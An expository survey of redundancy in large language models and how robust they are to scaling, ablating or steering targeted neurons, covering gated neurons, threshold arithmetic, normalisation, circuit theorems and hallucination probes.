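# Redundancy in Large Language Models and Their Robustness to Changes in Targeted Neurons

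## Neurons, circuits and what it means to perturb them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Such a network has redundancy when more of its components perform a function, or carry a piece of information, than the task needs. Redundancy matters in practice because researchers often try to change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a small group of components while the model runs, and spare components may reduce the effect.

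Suppose a researcher finds a few dozen neurons in a small model whose activity correlates with wrong answers, finds a similar group in a model several times larger, and triples the output of both groups. Both models become more likely to accept a false premise, but the larger one changes less. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported a difference of this kind across six open-weight models. The larger model may change less because it has more untouched neurons to make up for the altered ones. Whether that explanation is right, and whether larger models always change less, depends on what a neuron does, what the researcher changed, and which change in behaviour the researcher counted.

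### How a neuron works

A transformer, the usual type of language model, keeps a running vector called the residual stream at every token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and the attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer add to it. An attention head computes how relevant each earlier position is, mixes information from those positions accordingly, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A feed-forward neuron works at a single position. It computes one number from the stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the product back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next. The margin is the difference between the score of the model's answer and that of the rival answer. A perturbation that reduces the margin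 without eliminating it leaves the most likely answer unchanged.

Most current models, among them Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, compute the neuron's number with a gated design named SwiGLU, according to *Prox* (2026). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it one neuron at a time. Each neuron has a gate vector $g_j$, a linear input vector $u_j$ and an output vector $o_j$. Given the normalised residual stream $x$, its activation is

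$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x),$$

and it adds $a_j o_j$ to the stream. Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and comes close to its input for large positive ones, so the gate decides whether the neuron does much at all. The linear input then sets the sign. If $u_j \cdot x$ is negative while the gate is open, the neuron subtracts its output vector.

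Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate vector points in the direction for "a verb comes next", and whose input and output vectors both point in the direction for the word "review". When the context calls for a verb, the neuron pushes the stream further towards "review" if it already leans that way, and further away if it leans away. Across the 12 models they examined, neurons that strengthen the direction they respond to dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards neurons that remove it.

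There are a great many of these units. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in all, by the count of Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. To compare them, researchers need a measure of how much each one contributes. The raw activation will not do, since a neuron with a large activation and a short output vector hardly alters the stream. Gao and colleagues therefore use the contribution share, known as CETT, which divides the length of one neuron's output by the length of its layer's whole feed-forward output $h = \sum_j a_j o_j$:

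$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert a_j o_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The share measures length and ignores direction. A neuron that adds its output vector gets the same share as one that subtracts it equally strongly, and a neuron can have a high share while writing in a direction that does not affect the answer. The shares in a layer add up to more than one when neurons partly cancel each other.

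### Ways to perturb a model, and ways to read one

A targeted perturbation changes the activations of chosen components during a run and leaves the trained weights alone. The experimenter picks the components because of some link to a behaviour. The simplest version multiplies the activation of every neuron in a chosen set $S$ by a scaling factor $\alpha$, so that the layer's output becomes

$$h(\alpha) = h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{j \in S} a_j o_j.$$

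Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the neurons' contribution (ablation), $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and any value above 1 amplifies it. The common range from 0 to 3 is asymmetric, because ablation subtracts the group's contribution once while tripling adds it two more times. A larger effect at $\alpha = 3$ than at $\alpha = 0$ therefore does not by itself show that a model is more sensitive to amplification. Within one layer, the added vector grows in proportion to $\alpha - 1$, but later layers respond to it non-linearly, so the change in behaviour may not be proportional.

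Ablation can also replace a component's activation with its average, or with a value from a run on a different input, instead of zero. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this choice can change which components appear important for the same model and task. Substituting values from another input is also the basis of activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information, then copies one component's activation from one run into the other. If the clean run fails with the corrupted value, the model needed that component in that run. Copying the clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

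Researchers patch many components and connections in turn to find a circuit, a set of model components and connections that together carry out a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit operationally as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. By that definition, a task can have several circuits, and which one a researcher finds may depend on how they search.

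Steering instead adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at a chosen strength. Experimenters usually obtain this vector by recording the stream under two contrasting conditions and taking the difference, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering vectors as feature amplifiers, which fits their aim but obscures how steering differs from scaling a neuron. The effect of scaling depends on the neuron's existing activation. Tripling an activation of zero changes nothing, and tripling a negative activation makes the neuron subtract three times as much of its output vector. Steering adds its vector even when the input gives no reason for it. Its strength also has no natural unit, whereas $\alpha = 1$ in scaling always marks the model's ordinary state.

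A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether an answer is false, from a model's activations without changing the model. A sparse probe is trained with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, so it also selects a short list of neurons. Gao and colleagues used this method to find their H-neurons, which are feed-forward neurons whose contribution predicts a hallucinated answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those neurons, but not that the model uses them to produce the answer, and still less that they are the only neurons with the information. When the activations of several neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one neuron more or less arbitrarily and discard the others.

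### Four meanings of redundancy

The working definition of redundancy, having more components than the task needs, covers at least four different arrangements. Papers on language models often use the same word for all of them.

The simplest form of redundancy is duplication, where several components do the same thing in the same way and any of them could stand in for another. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites work by Doimo and colleagues, who found that wide neural networks form groups of nearly identical neurons. Larger language models are usually wider, so they may also contain more duplicates. But the finding concerns neural networks in general, and a separate measurement would be needed to show that language models gain copies of the neurons behind a given behaviour as they grow.

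A signal can also be spread over many neurons that each carry a small part of it and are not copies of each other. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons their sparse probes selected in Gemma 3 4B correlated strongly (above 0.7 in absolute value) with some neuron that the probes had left out. One would expect this if the selected neurons were samples from a wider signal, although a high correlation alone does not distinguish a near-copy from a neuron that merely shares some of its inputs. A spread-out signal is redundant only to the extent that the model can do without part of it. If a thousand neurons each supply a thousandth of a signal, an experimenter can remove several hundred without harm when the model needs half of the signal, but very few when it needs nearly all of it.

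In biology, Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that it occurs at every level, from genes to populations. A paper on the immune system, *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, illustrates the idea with boats. A boat with two engines has redundancy in the engineer's sense, while a boat with sails and oars is degenerate. Bad fuel stops both engines but does not affect the oars. However, sails and oars are not equally good in all weather. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, distinguish degeneracy from redundancy because structurally different elements may produce different outputs in a different context. Even life scientists do not always make this distinction.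 *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) criticizes research on motor control for still treating cases of degeneracy as redundancy.

Language models seem to have something similar. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models in the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the trained numbers in a model). The circuits differed in structure, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. They compare this to Edelman and Gally's degeneracy, but also suggest that some of the variety comes from the search method, which has to choose between connections that are individually dispensable.

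The remaining arrangement is a backup that becomes active only after damage. Researchers who remove an important attention head sometimes find that later components change their output in ways that offset part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish this from the existence of several equivalent circuits. The distinction matters for measuring redundancy because a probe on an undamaged model can miss a backup that does little until another component is damaged. It is also an open question, in principle, whether a mechanism that makes up for a missing contribution would also counteract an excessive one, so findings from ablation can't be assumed to hold for amplification.

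### Three kinds of failure

"Failure" needs the same care, because a perturbed model can go wrong in at least three ways.

A model can give a plausible answer that is factually wrong or unsupported, which researchers call a hallucination. They usually test for hallucinations with trivia or other questions that have known answers.

A language model can over-comply, which means going along with a false premise, misleading context, a mistaken objection or a harmful request. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a model over-complies if it describes the feathers of cats when asked about them. That answer is also false, but over-compliance doesn't always involve falsehood, as when a model gives accurate instructions for making a weapon. A model can also make a false statement without over-complying, for example by giving a wrong date in reply to an honest question.

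A perturbed model can also stop producing coherent text, and repeat itself or string together unrelated words. An experimenter who records only one score can easily miss this. For example, a model that can no longer form sentences can't give usable instructions for a weapon, so its compliance rate may fall as though it had become more careful.

Much of the evidence concerns only one of these outcomes, so results that look contradictory may be about different ones. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that switching off H-neurons left the rate of hallucinated answers almost unchanged in three models. Gao and colleagues had reported that scaling such neurons changed over-compliance. Both findings can be true, because changing these neurons could affect how often a model accepts false premises or gives in to a pushy user without affecting how often it gets trivia questions wrong.

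### The two claims

The common account is that larger models resist targeted perturbation better than smaller ones because they are more redundant, but that strong amplification still overcomes this resistance.

The claim about redundancy is that larger models change less under the same intervention because they are more redundant. The comparison could hold even if the explanation were wrong. A larger model might change less because its margins are wider, because its training was different, or because the probe picked out a smaller share of the neurons that matter. The interventions may not be equivalent either, since an $\alpha$ of 3 on thirty neurons in one model may be a very different perturbation from an $\alpha$ of 3 on three hundred in another. To support the causal claim, a study would have to measure redundancy, in one of its four senses, in the same models that it perturbs, and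 show that the models with more of it change less under a comparable perturbation. Gao and colleagues did not measure redundancy. They reported the difference by model size and wrote that larger models likely have "greater intrinsic robustness", which restates the observation more than it explains it.

The claim about amplification is close to trivial if "defeats" includes producing incoherent text, since a large enough disturbance will presumably break any network. It becomes interesting if the model still writes fluently but its answers are false or over-compliant. Testing that version requires measuring both coherence and behaviour at each strength of amplification.

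## Why redundancy should help, and why it has a limit

A little arithmetic shows why spare components should protect a model, and also why a strong enough push gets past them. Take a prompt that the model answers correctly. The margin of the right answer over its rival is roughly a sum, because each component adds a vector to the residual stream and that vector moves the two scores apart or together. Suppose a chosen group of neurons lowers the margin by $c$, while everything else in the model raises it by a total of $S$. If an experimenter multiplies the group's activations by the scaling factor $\alpha$, the margin becomes

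$$m(\alpha) = S - \alpha c,$$

and the answer flips when $\alpha$ passes $S/c$.

Let $S = 10$. With $c = 4$, the unperturbed model has a margin of 6, and the answer flips at $\alpha = 2.5$. With $c = 2$, the unperturbed margin is 8, and the answer flips at $\alpha = 5$. An experimenter who stops at $\alpha = 3$ would see no change in the answer when $c = 2$ and could easily conclude that the model is immune. Reducing the targeted group's share raises the threshold but never removes it, and even with $c = 0.1$ the answer flips at $\alpha = 100$.

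Redundancy can raise the threshold by making $S$ larger or $c$ smaller, but having more neurons doesn't guarantee either. Suppose a larger model has twice as many neurons supporting the right answer, each as strong as before. Then $S$ is 20, and the threshold for a group with $c = 4$ rises from $\alpha = 2.5$ to $\alpha = 5$. If the model also has twice as many opposing neurons and the probe finds all of them, $c$ is 8 and the threshold is back at 2.5. If the larger model instead divides the same support of 10 among twice as many neurons, each half as strong, the threshold for a group with $c = 4$ stays at 2.5.

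Each prompt has its own $S$ and $c$, and therefore its own threshold. The failure rate at a given $\alpha$ is the proportion of prompts whose threshold is below $\alpha$, so it usually rises gradually instead of jumping at one value. One model's rate may rise faster than another's simply because more of its prompts started with small margins.

This threshold model assumes that the targeted neurons are in one layer, that their activations stay fixed apart from the scaling, and that later layers do not respond to the change. It also ignores normalisation, the rescaling that a transformer applies to the stream before using it.

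### Removal has a worst case and amplification does not

Suppose $n$ neurons support the right answer equally, so that each contributes $S/n$. Removing $k$ of them lowers the margin by at most $kS/n$. With $S = 10$ and $n = 100$, removing five neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, and removing all hundred lowers it by 10. The loss can't go further, because removal can only reduce each neuron's output to zero. Amplifying a group that opposes the right answer has no such limit. A group with $c = 4$ lowers the margin by 4 in the ordinary run, by 12 at $\alpha = 3$ and by 40 at $\alpha = 10$. Removing that group would raise the margin by only 4.

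El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, prove a more general version of this asymmetry for networks whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. They suppose that a network approximates some target function to within an error of $\varepsilon'$, while the task only requires a looser $\varepsilon$. The difference is the slack that over-provision buys. In a network with one hidden layer, silencing a neuron shifts the output by at most $w_m$, the largest weight from any neuron to the output. The network therefore stays accurate enough after losing any set of neurons up to the size

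$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}.$$

With a slack of 0.1 and a largest weight of 0.01, any ten neurons can fail. The bound is tight. In the worst case, an adversary silences the neurons with the largest weights on an input where those neurons are fully active, which resembles a targeted experiment.

According to the formula, a network with twice as many neurons and half the weight on each can lose twice as many neurons, which is the same fraction as before. A larger model built this way would better tolerate the loss of a fixed number of neurons, but it would be no more robust when an experimenter targets a fixed percentage of them.

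El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat neurons that can send any value as a separate case and call them Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. If nothing limits the value, no network tolerates even one such neuron, because a neuron in the last layer can always send a number large enough to outweigh everything else. Limiting the value restores some tolerance, which shrinks as the limit rises.

Scaling a neuron's output is an intermediate case between silencing the neuron and letting it produce arbitrary output. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ shifts the result by at most $(\alpha - 1)w_m$, so the same reasoning allows for $(\varepsilon - \varepsilon')/((\alpha-1)w_m)$ amplified neurons. In the example above, that means ten neurons at $\alpha = 2$, five at $\alpha = 3$, one at $\alpha = 11$ and none above that.

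In deeper networks, every later neuron can pass the error on. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound, the possible damage grows with the number of working neurons in each later layer and with the largest weight there, so extra width helps only if the weights shrink to match. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also conclude that, for any given set of limited failures, some network exists that tolerates it. Over-provision can therefore protect a network in principle, but this result doesn't establish whether training a language model produces such a network.

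### Votes and sums

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use redundancy to build a reliable machine out of unreliable components, by running copies of a computation and taking the majority result. If three copies each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, a majority of them fails only 2.8% of the time.

Majority voting works because a faulty copy has only one vote, however badly it fails. Averaging lacks this protection. If 99 components output 1 and a faulty one outputs −1,000, the majority is still 1, but the average is about −9. The same problem arises when many computers train one model together, each sending a server its proposed update (a gradient). *ByzSecAgg* (2023) notes that a single faulty computer can cause an arbitrarily large error if the server averages the gradients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced a safer rule,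 Krum, which picks the gradient closest to its neighbours. Krum tolerates $A$ faulty computers out of $N$ as long as $N > 2A + 2$, so a group of eleven can include four faulty ones.

The residual stream adds up the contributions of a model's components, without taking a majority vote or discarding outliers. The engineering result therefore applies to language models only while each component's contribution stays near its normal size, and amplification breaks that condition.

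Even a robust rule weakens when the faulty parts act together. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two hostile ones, −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The median still falls within the range of the honest values, whereas the average of all five, −1.14, does not. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* describes a cleverer attack on a rule that picks the gradient nearest the average. All but one of the colluders propose extreme values that move the average far from the honest gradients, and the last proposes that new average, so the rule picks it.

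### Why chosen neurons outdo random ones

Coordination matters in the same way for neurons. Take $k$ output vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each of length 1. The squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = k + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

If all the vectors point the same way, each of the $k(k-1)$ cross terms equals 1 and the sum has length $k$. If they are unrelated, the positive and negative cross terms roughly cancel, which leaves a length of about $\sqrt{k}$. For 100 neurons, the sum has length 100 if they are aligned and about 10 if they are unrelated.

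The same holds for effects on the margin. Suppose each of 100 chosen neurons lowers the margin by 0.04. Together they lower it by $c = 4$, so with $S = 10$ the answer flips at $\alpha = 2.5$. If 100 random neurons have effects of the same size but with random signs, their net effect is typically about 0.4, and half the time it raises the margin. When it lowers the margin, the answer flips at around $\alpha = 25$. Most random neurons presumably also have smaller individual effects on this margin, which widens the gap further.

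A guarantee against random failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness to targeted failure. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) bounds the output error when each neuron fails with a small probability, assuming that neighbouring neurons in a layer are similar. Such a bound doesn't apply when an experimenter picks neurons for their link to a behaviour, because the choice isn't random. Experimenters often perturb a random group of the same size as a control. If this has little effect compared with perturbing the chosen neurons, the chosen neurons probably push in a common direction.

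A sparse probe doesn't guarantee that neurons' output vectors are aligned either, because contribution shares don't measure direction. Two neurons' activations may rise and fall together across prompts while their output vectors point in unrelated directions. Amplifying both neurons then has less than double the effect of amplifying one.

Redundancy can also make a model less robust. Copies of a helpful neuron protect the model when an experimenter removes a few of them. But copies of a neuron have aligned outputs by definition, so when an experimenter amplifies copies of a harmful neuron together, their effects add up fully. Redundancy therefore protects the answer only when the copied neurons support it, or when the copying causes the probe to miss some of the harmful ones.

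### What normalisation changes

A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, and again before computing the final scores, so the layers and the scores depend only on the stream's direction. Let $r$ be what the rest of the model adds to the stream, and $u$ the summed output of the targeted group in an ordinary run. If the group's output is multiplied by $\alpha$, the stream becomes $r + \alpha u$, and its direction turns towards $u$ as $\alpha$ grows.

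Suppose $r$ has length 10, $u$ has length 2 and the two are perpendicular. At $\alpha = 1$ the combined vector lies 11 degrees from $r$, and after normalisation the component along $r$ is 98% of the total length. At $\alpha = 5$ the angle is 45 degrees and the component along $r$ is 71%. At $\alpha = 50$ the component is 10%, and the group's output vector largely determines the model's output. The output has saturated by this point, so raising $\alpha$ to 500 would hardly change the scores.

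In the one-layer case, normalisation does not change the threshold. Dividing the stream by its length scales both answers' scores by the same factor, so the margin keeps its sign and still crosses zero at $\alpha = S/c$. As $\alpha$ grows further, the margin would fall to minus infinity without normalisation, but with it the margin levels off at a value that depends only on the direction of $u$.

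Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a corresponding result for a full transformer in which the later layers can respond to an added steering vector $v$. The final stream is the sum of the original stream, the steering vector times its strength, and everything the later layers add. Each later layer normalises its input, so what it adds stays within fixed limits at any steering strength. The steering term grows without limit as the strength increases, so it eventually dominates. As the strength goes to infinity, the scores converge to those the model would compute from the normalised steering vector alone, whatever the prompt was. The result requires only that the steering vector be non-zero at every token position (after subtracting its mean, if the model's normalisation subtracts the mean).

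This limits how much self-repair can help. In the threshold model, suppose the later layers can add at most $R$ to the margin in response to the perturbation. The answer then flips at $\alpha = (S + R)/c$ at the latest. With $S = 10$, $c = 4$ and $R = 5$, repair delays the flip from $\alpha = 2.5$ to at most $\alpha = 3.75$. The later layers may also reduce the margin and make the answer flip sooner, since nothing in the argument requires their response to help.

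The result needs some adjustment for scaled neurons because $u$, unlike a steering vector, varies with the prompt. A model with strongly amplified neurons can therefore still depend somewhat on its input, through whatever those few activations encode. When the group spans several layers, the later layers' response is no longer bounded, because it includes the output of amplified neurons, which also grows with $\alpha$.

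At the limit, the model's next token is whichever one the dominant vector favours most, so the model gives the right answer only if that happens to be the favoured token. The favoured token could be the start of a false statement, a word of agreement or a stray punctuation mark. We can predict from saturation that the model will stop answering the question, but not which of the three kinds of failure the user will see.

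### How strength reshapes the next token

The behaviour before that limit matters more in practice. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this behaviour exactly for a simplified language model. They divide the vocabulary into concepts that share no tokens, and assume that every context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has one probability of following any context from its own concept, and a lower probability of following any other context. The model gives each context a freely chosen vector and turns it into scores with a single matrix, without attention, feed-forward layers or normalisation. It has learned the training probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that single-concept contexts are unrealistic, and use them to isolate the effect of strength.

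The steering vector is the difference between the average vectors of contexts that do and do not express a target concept. Write $\beta$ for its strength, which is 0 in an unsteered model (where the scaling factor $\alpha$ would be 1). Each token $z$ has a log-odds value $M(z)$, which measures how much likelier the token is after the target contexts than after the others. If $p(z)$ is the token's unsteered probability, steering changes it to

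$$p_\beta(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\beta M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\beta M(z')}}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore changes linearly with $\beta$, just as the margin in the threshold model does with $\alpha$. For example, suppose the right answer has an unsteered probability of 80% and $M = -1$. Two tokens from the target concept, A and B, have unsteered probabilities of 5% and 15%, with $M = 2$ for A and $M = 1$ for B.

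| Strength $\beta$ | Right answer | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 87% | 13% |

Token B overtakes the right answer at a steering strength of about 0.84, then loses probability to token A. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall is the general pattern. A token's probability rises as long as its log-odds exceed the average over the model's current predictions. Steering keeps raising that average until it exceeds the log-odds of every token except those with the highest, whose probabilities keep rising. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it. Tokens with the lowest log-odds only become less likely.

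For a whole concept the pattern is simpler. The target concept's total probability always increases with strength, along an S-shaped curve. A concept that contains none of the tokens with extreme log-odds loses all its probability under very strong steering in either direction. (The paper's commentary has such a concept returning to its unsteered probability, but the formula and the proof both send it to zero.)

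Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate the effect on cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text that actually follows. For small strengths, the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\beta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\;\beta^2,$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts of the variance of the log-odds. In the example above the variance is about 0.85, so the increase is roughly $0.42\beta^2$. Doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. The square comes from the assumption of perfect training: a model that already predicts as well as possible sits at the bottom of a valley, where a small step in any direction costs almost nothing. A real model isn't exactly at the bottom, and a small push could even improve its predictions on some texts.

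The target concept's probability, by contrast, at first rises in direct proportion to the steering strength. At low strengths, the behaviour therefore changes faster than general prediction deteriorates. This gives a theoretical reason to expect a range of strengths in which a steered model is still fluent but already answers differently. The more interesting version of the claim about amplification requires such a range, but the theory doesn't determine how wide it is in a real model. The reported curves from eleven models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly match the theory, with some exceptions in how often the target concept appears.

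The simplified model does not predict any benefit from size. Its steered probabilities depend only on $p$ and $M$, which both come from the training data. Two models that learned the same data perfectly would respond identically at the same $\beta$, even if they had different numbers of dimensions. If larger models do change less, the cause must be something the theory leaves out, such as normalisation, later layers or how well each model has learned its data.

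### When two circuits can preserve the same task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem that explicitly involves redundancy. It concerns circuits with low overlap. Two circuits have low overlap if they share only a small fraction of their combined connections. A circuit preserves a task if the model stays about as accurate with every connection outside the circuit set to zero. In the proof, a connection is what one attention head or one whole feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, so the proof does not deal with individual neurons.

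The theorem assumes a model without normalisation, in which the effects of connections on the scores add up approximately linearly. It also assumes two sets of connections, or circuits, that have low overlap and whose total effects differ by at most $\delta$ on any score. On every prompt, the full model must score the right answer above its rival by a margin of at least $\gamma$, and running either circuit alone must change each score by at most $\delta$, where $\delta < \gamma/2$. Both circuits then give the full model's answer on every prompt. If the right answer's score falls by at most $\delta$ and the rival's rises by at most $\delta$, the margin shrinks by at most $2\delta$ and stays positive. With a margin of 10, each score can move by 4.9 without changing the answer.

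Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to argue that such pairs should exist. They list each connection's effect on every score for every prompt, which gives $D$ numbers, and sort the possible circuits into bins by their total effects. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin and so have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per bin, at least two in some bin must also overlap little. The number of possible circuits grows very fast with depth and with the number of heads, which they take as a reason to expect alternative circuits in large models.

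But the number of bins also grows exponentially, and is at least $2^D$. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 156 connections in the proof's sense, so it has at most $2^{156}$ circuits. If the task compares two scores per prompt, $D$ is twice the number of prompts. With 78 or more prompts, there are then at least as many bins as circuits, and a match is no longer guaranteed. Real effects are probably similar across prompts, which would make matches far more common than the bound suggests, but the proof doesn't use this.

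The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. It assumes that each circuit agrees with the full model, which experiments have to establish. Chen and colleagues find pairs of circuits with low overlap that perform well on several tasks in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Both models are small, and the tests do not compare redundancy across model sizes.

A second circuit would not necessarily protect a model against amplification either. The theorem describes each circuit running with everything else set to zero, but in a targeted perturbation the rest of the model stays active, and an amplified group writes into the same residual stream that both circuits use. The second circuit may still carry the answer if an experimenter removes part of the first. But if the experimenter amplifies an opposing group, the answer still flips at $S/c$, where $S$ is the total that the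 two circuits supply together. Neither the theorem nor the theory of steering strength settles whether that ratio rises with model size, which is an empirical question.

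## How widely a signal is spread across neurons and circuits

The scaling factor at which an answer flips depends on how much of the model's support for that answer lies outside the perturbed group. Researchers have looked for this outside support by reading activations to count the neurons that carry a signal, and by mapping circuits to count the different sets of connections that can perform a task.

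### Reading hallucinations from random neurons

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of hallucination in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised in medicine. Each model answered about 21,000 medical questions from four datasets. The researchers labelled the answers as correct or hallucinated, then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the neurons of a single layer at the point where the answer begins. They tried every layer and reported the best one.

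They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Vankadaru and colleagues varied how many neurons ($k$) a probe could use to find out how many it needs. Some probes used the $k$ neurons that individually best separated the two kinds of answer, and others used $k$ random neurons from the same layer. The selected neurons did clearly better only when $k$ was below about 50, and the random ones caught up by about 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons (3.5% of the layer) gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe and 0.815 for the full layer.

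A probe trained on 500 neurons scores higher than one trained on all 14,336. The full layer includes those 500 neurons, so the larger probe's lower score must come from the difficulty of estimating 14,336 weights from roughly 17,000 training answers.

The researchers also trained sparse probes like those of Gao and colleagues. These probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons in one layer, or 15% to 27% of it, whereas Gao and colleagues' H-neurons made up less than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons. The number of neurons a sparse probe keeps depends on the strength of the penalty, so the two results don't directly conflict. But they suggest that a short list of H-neurons is a sample from a much longer one.

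Most of the signal also lies along one direction. A probe using only the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons that carry noisy versions of the same number, which would explain why almost any few hundred of them are enough.

There is a serious complication, however. The AUROC pools four datasets on which the models' error rates differ enormously. Meditron-7B got 74% of the questions from one medical exam wrong, but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A probe could score well on the pooled data merely by recognising which dataset a question came from. From the counts that Vankadaru and colleagues give for each dataset, one can calculate the AUROC of a classifier that knows the dataset and nothing else:

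| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Full layer | Dataset alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, a classifier given only the dataset a question came from performs nearly as well as one given the neuron activations. Probes trained within either of the two exam datasets reach only 0.55 to 0.60 in these models, which confirms that the probes trained on pooled data rely largely on differences between datasets. The sweep over $k$ may therefore mainly show that any few hundred neurons are enough to identify the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B provides the best evidence for a widely spread hallucination signal, because its probes reach about 0.85 and 0.78 within the same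 two exam datasets, although its sweep also used the pooled data.

### Different neurons, similar geometry

The neurons that best predict hallucination also change from one token position to the next. Vankadaru and colleagues compared the top 50 neurons at the end of the prompt with the top 50 at the start of the answer. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.004 to 0.032 across the models, so the two sets shared about three neurons at most. Random sets would overlap by 0.001 to 0.004.

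The overall pattern of activity changed much less. The researchers measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far inputs that look alike in one set of activations also look alike in another. CKA equals 1 when the two sets are identical apart from rotation and scaling, even if no individual neuron plays the same role in both. For the top 500 neurons at each position, it was between 0.86 and 0.95. The researchers conclude that the model expresses one stable pattern through different neurons at different positions.

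That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement. They report a random baseline for the overlap between lists but not for CKA, and questions from four datasets with different formats might form similar groups in almost any 500 neurons. The low overlap is more informative. The list also changes with the measure used to rank neurons at a single position. Top-50 lists based on contribution share and on gate output alone overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.04, yet the two measures supported almost equally good probes.

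An experimenter who scales the top 50 neurons at every position is scaling a group that ranked highest at only one position. If the model's output hardly changes, other neurons may have compensated, or the group may have been the wrong one for most of the text.

### Transfer between domains

If a model had a single hallucination signal, a probe trained on one domain should also work on others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* tested this in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each model, the study trained a sparse probe on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 when probes were tested on the domain they were trained on, and only 0.563 when they were tested on a different one.

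Probes transferred better between some domains than others. Probes trained on law reached 0.698 on science, and those trained on science reached 0.722 on law. At the other extreme, a probe trained on code in Nemotron-Mini-4B reached only 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually gave the correct answer the higher score.

The researchers offer three explanations. Each domain's knowledge may be in different neurons, each domain may need different reasoning, or the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy may vary by domain. They favour the first two but acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which is correct. They interpret the scores below 0.5 as a sign that some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

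A simpler explanation for some of these scores is that the probe detected which answer the model gave. Questions in both the code and moral datasets have only two possible answers. If a model's errors come mostly from choosing the first option on one dataset and the second option on the other, a probe that detects the chosen option will be right on one dataset and backwards on the other. The Nemotron code probe fits this explanation rather well. It reached only 0.563 on code, so it had barely learned to detect errors, yet it strongly separated the moral answers in the wrong direction. That result is based on only 66 moral answers.

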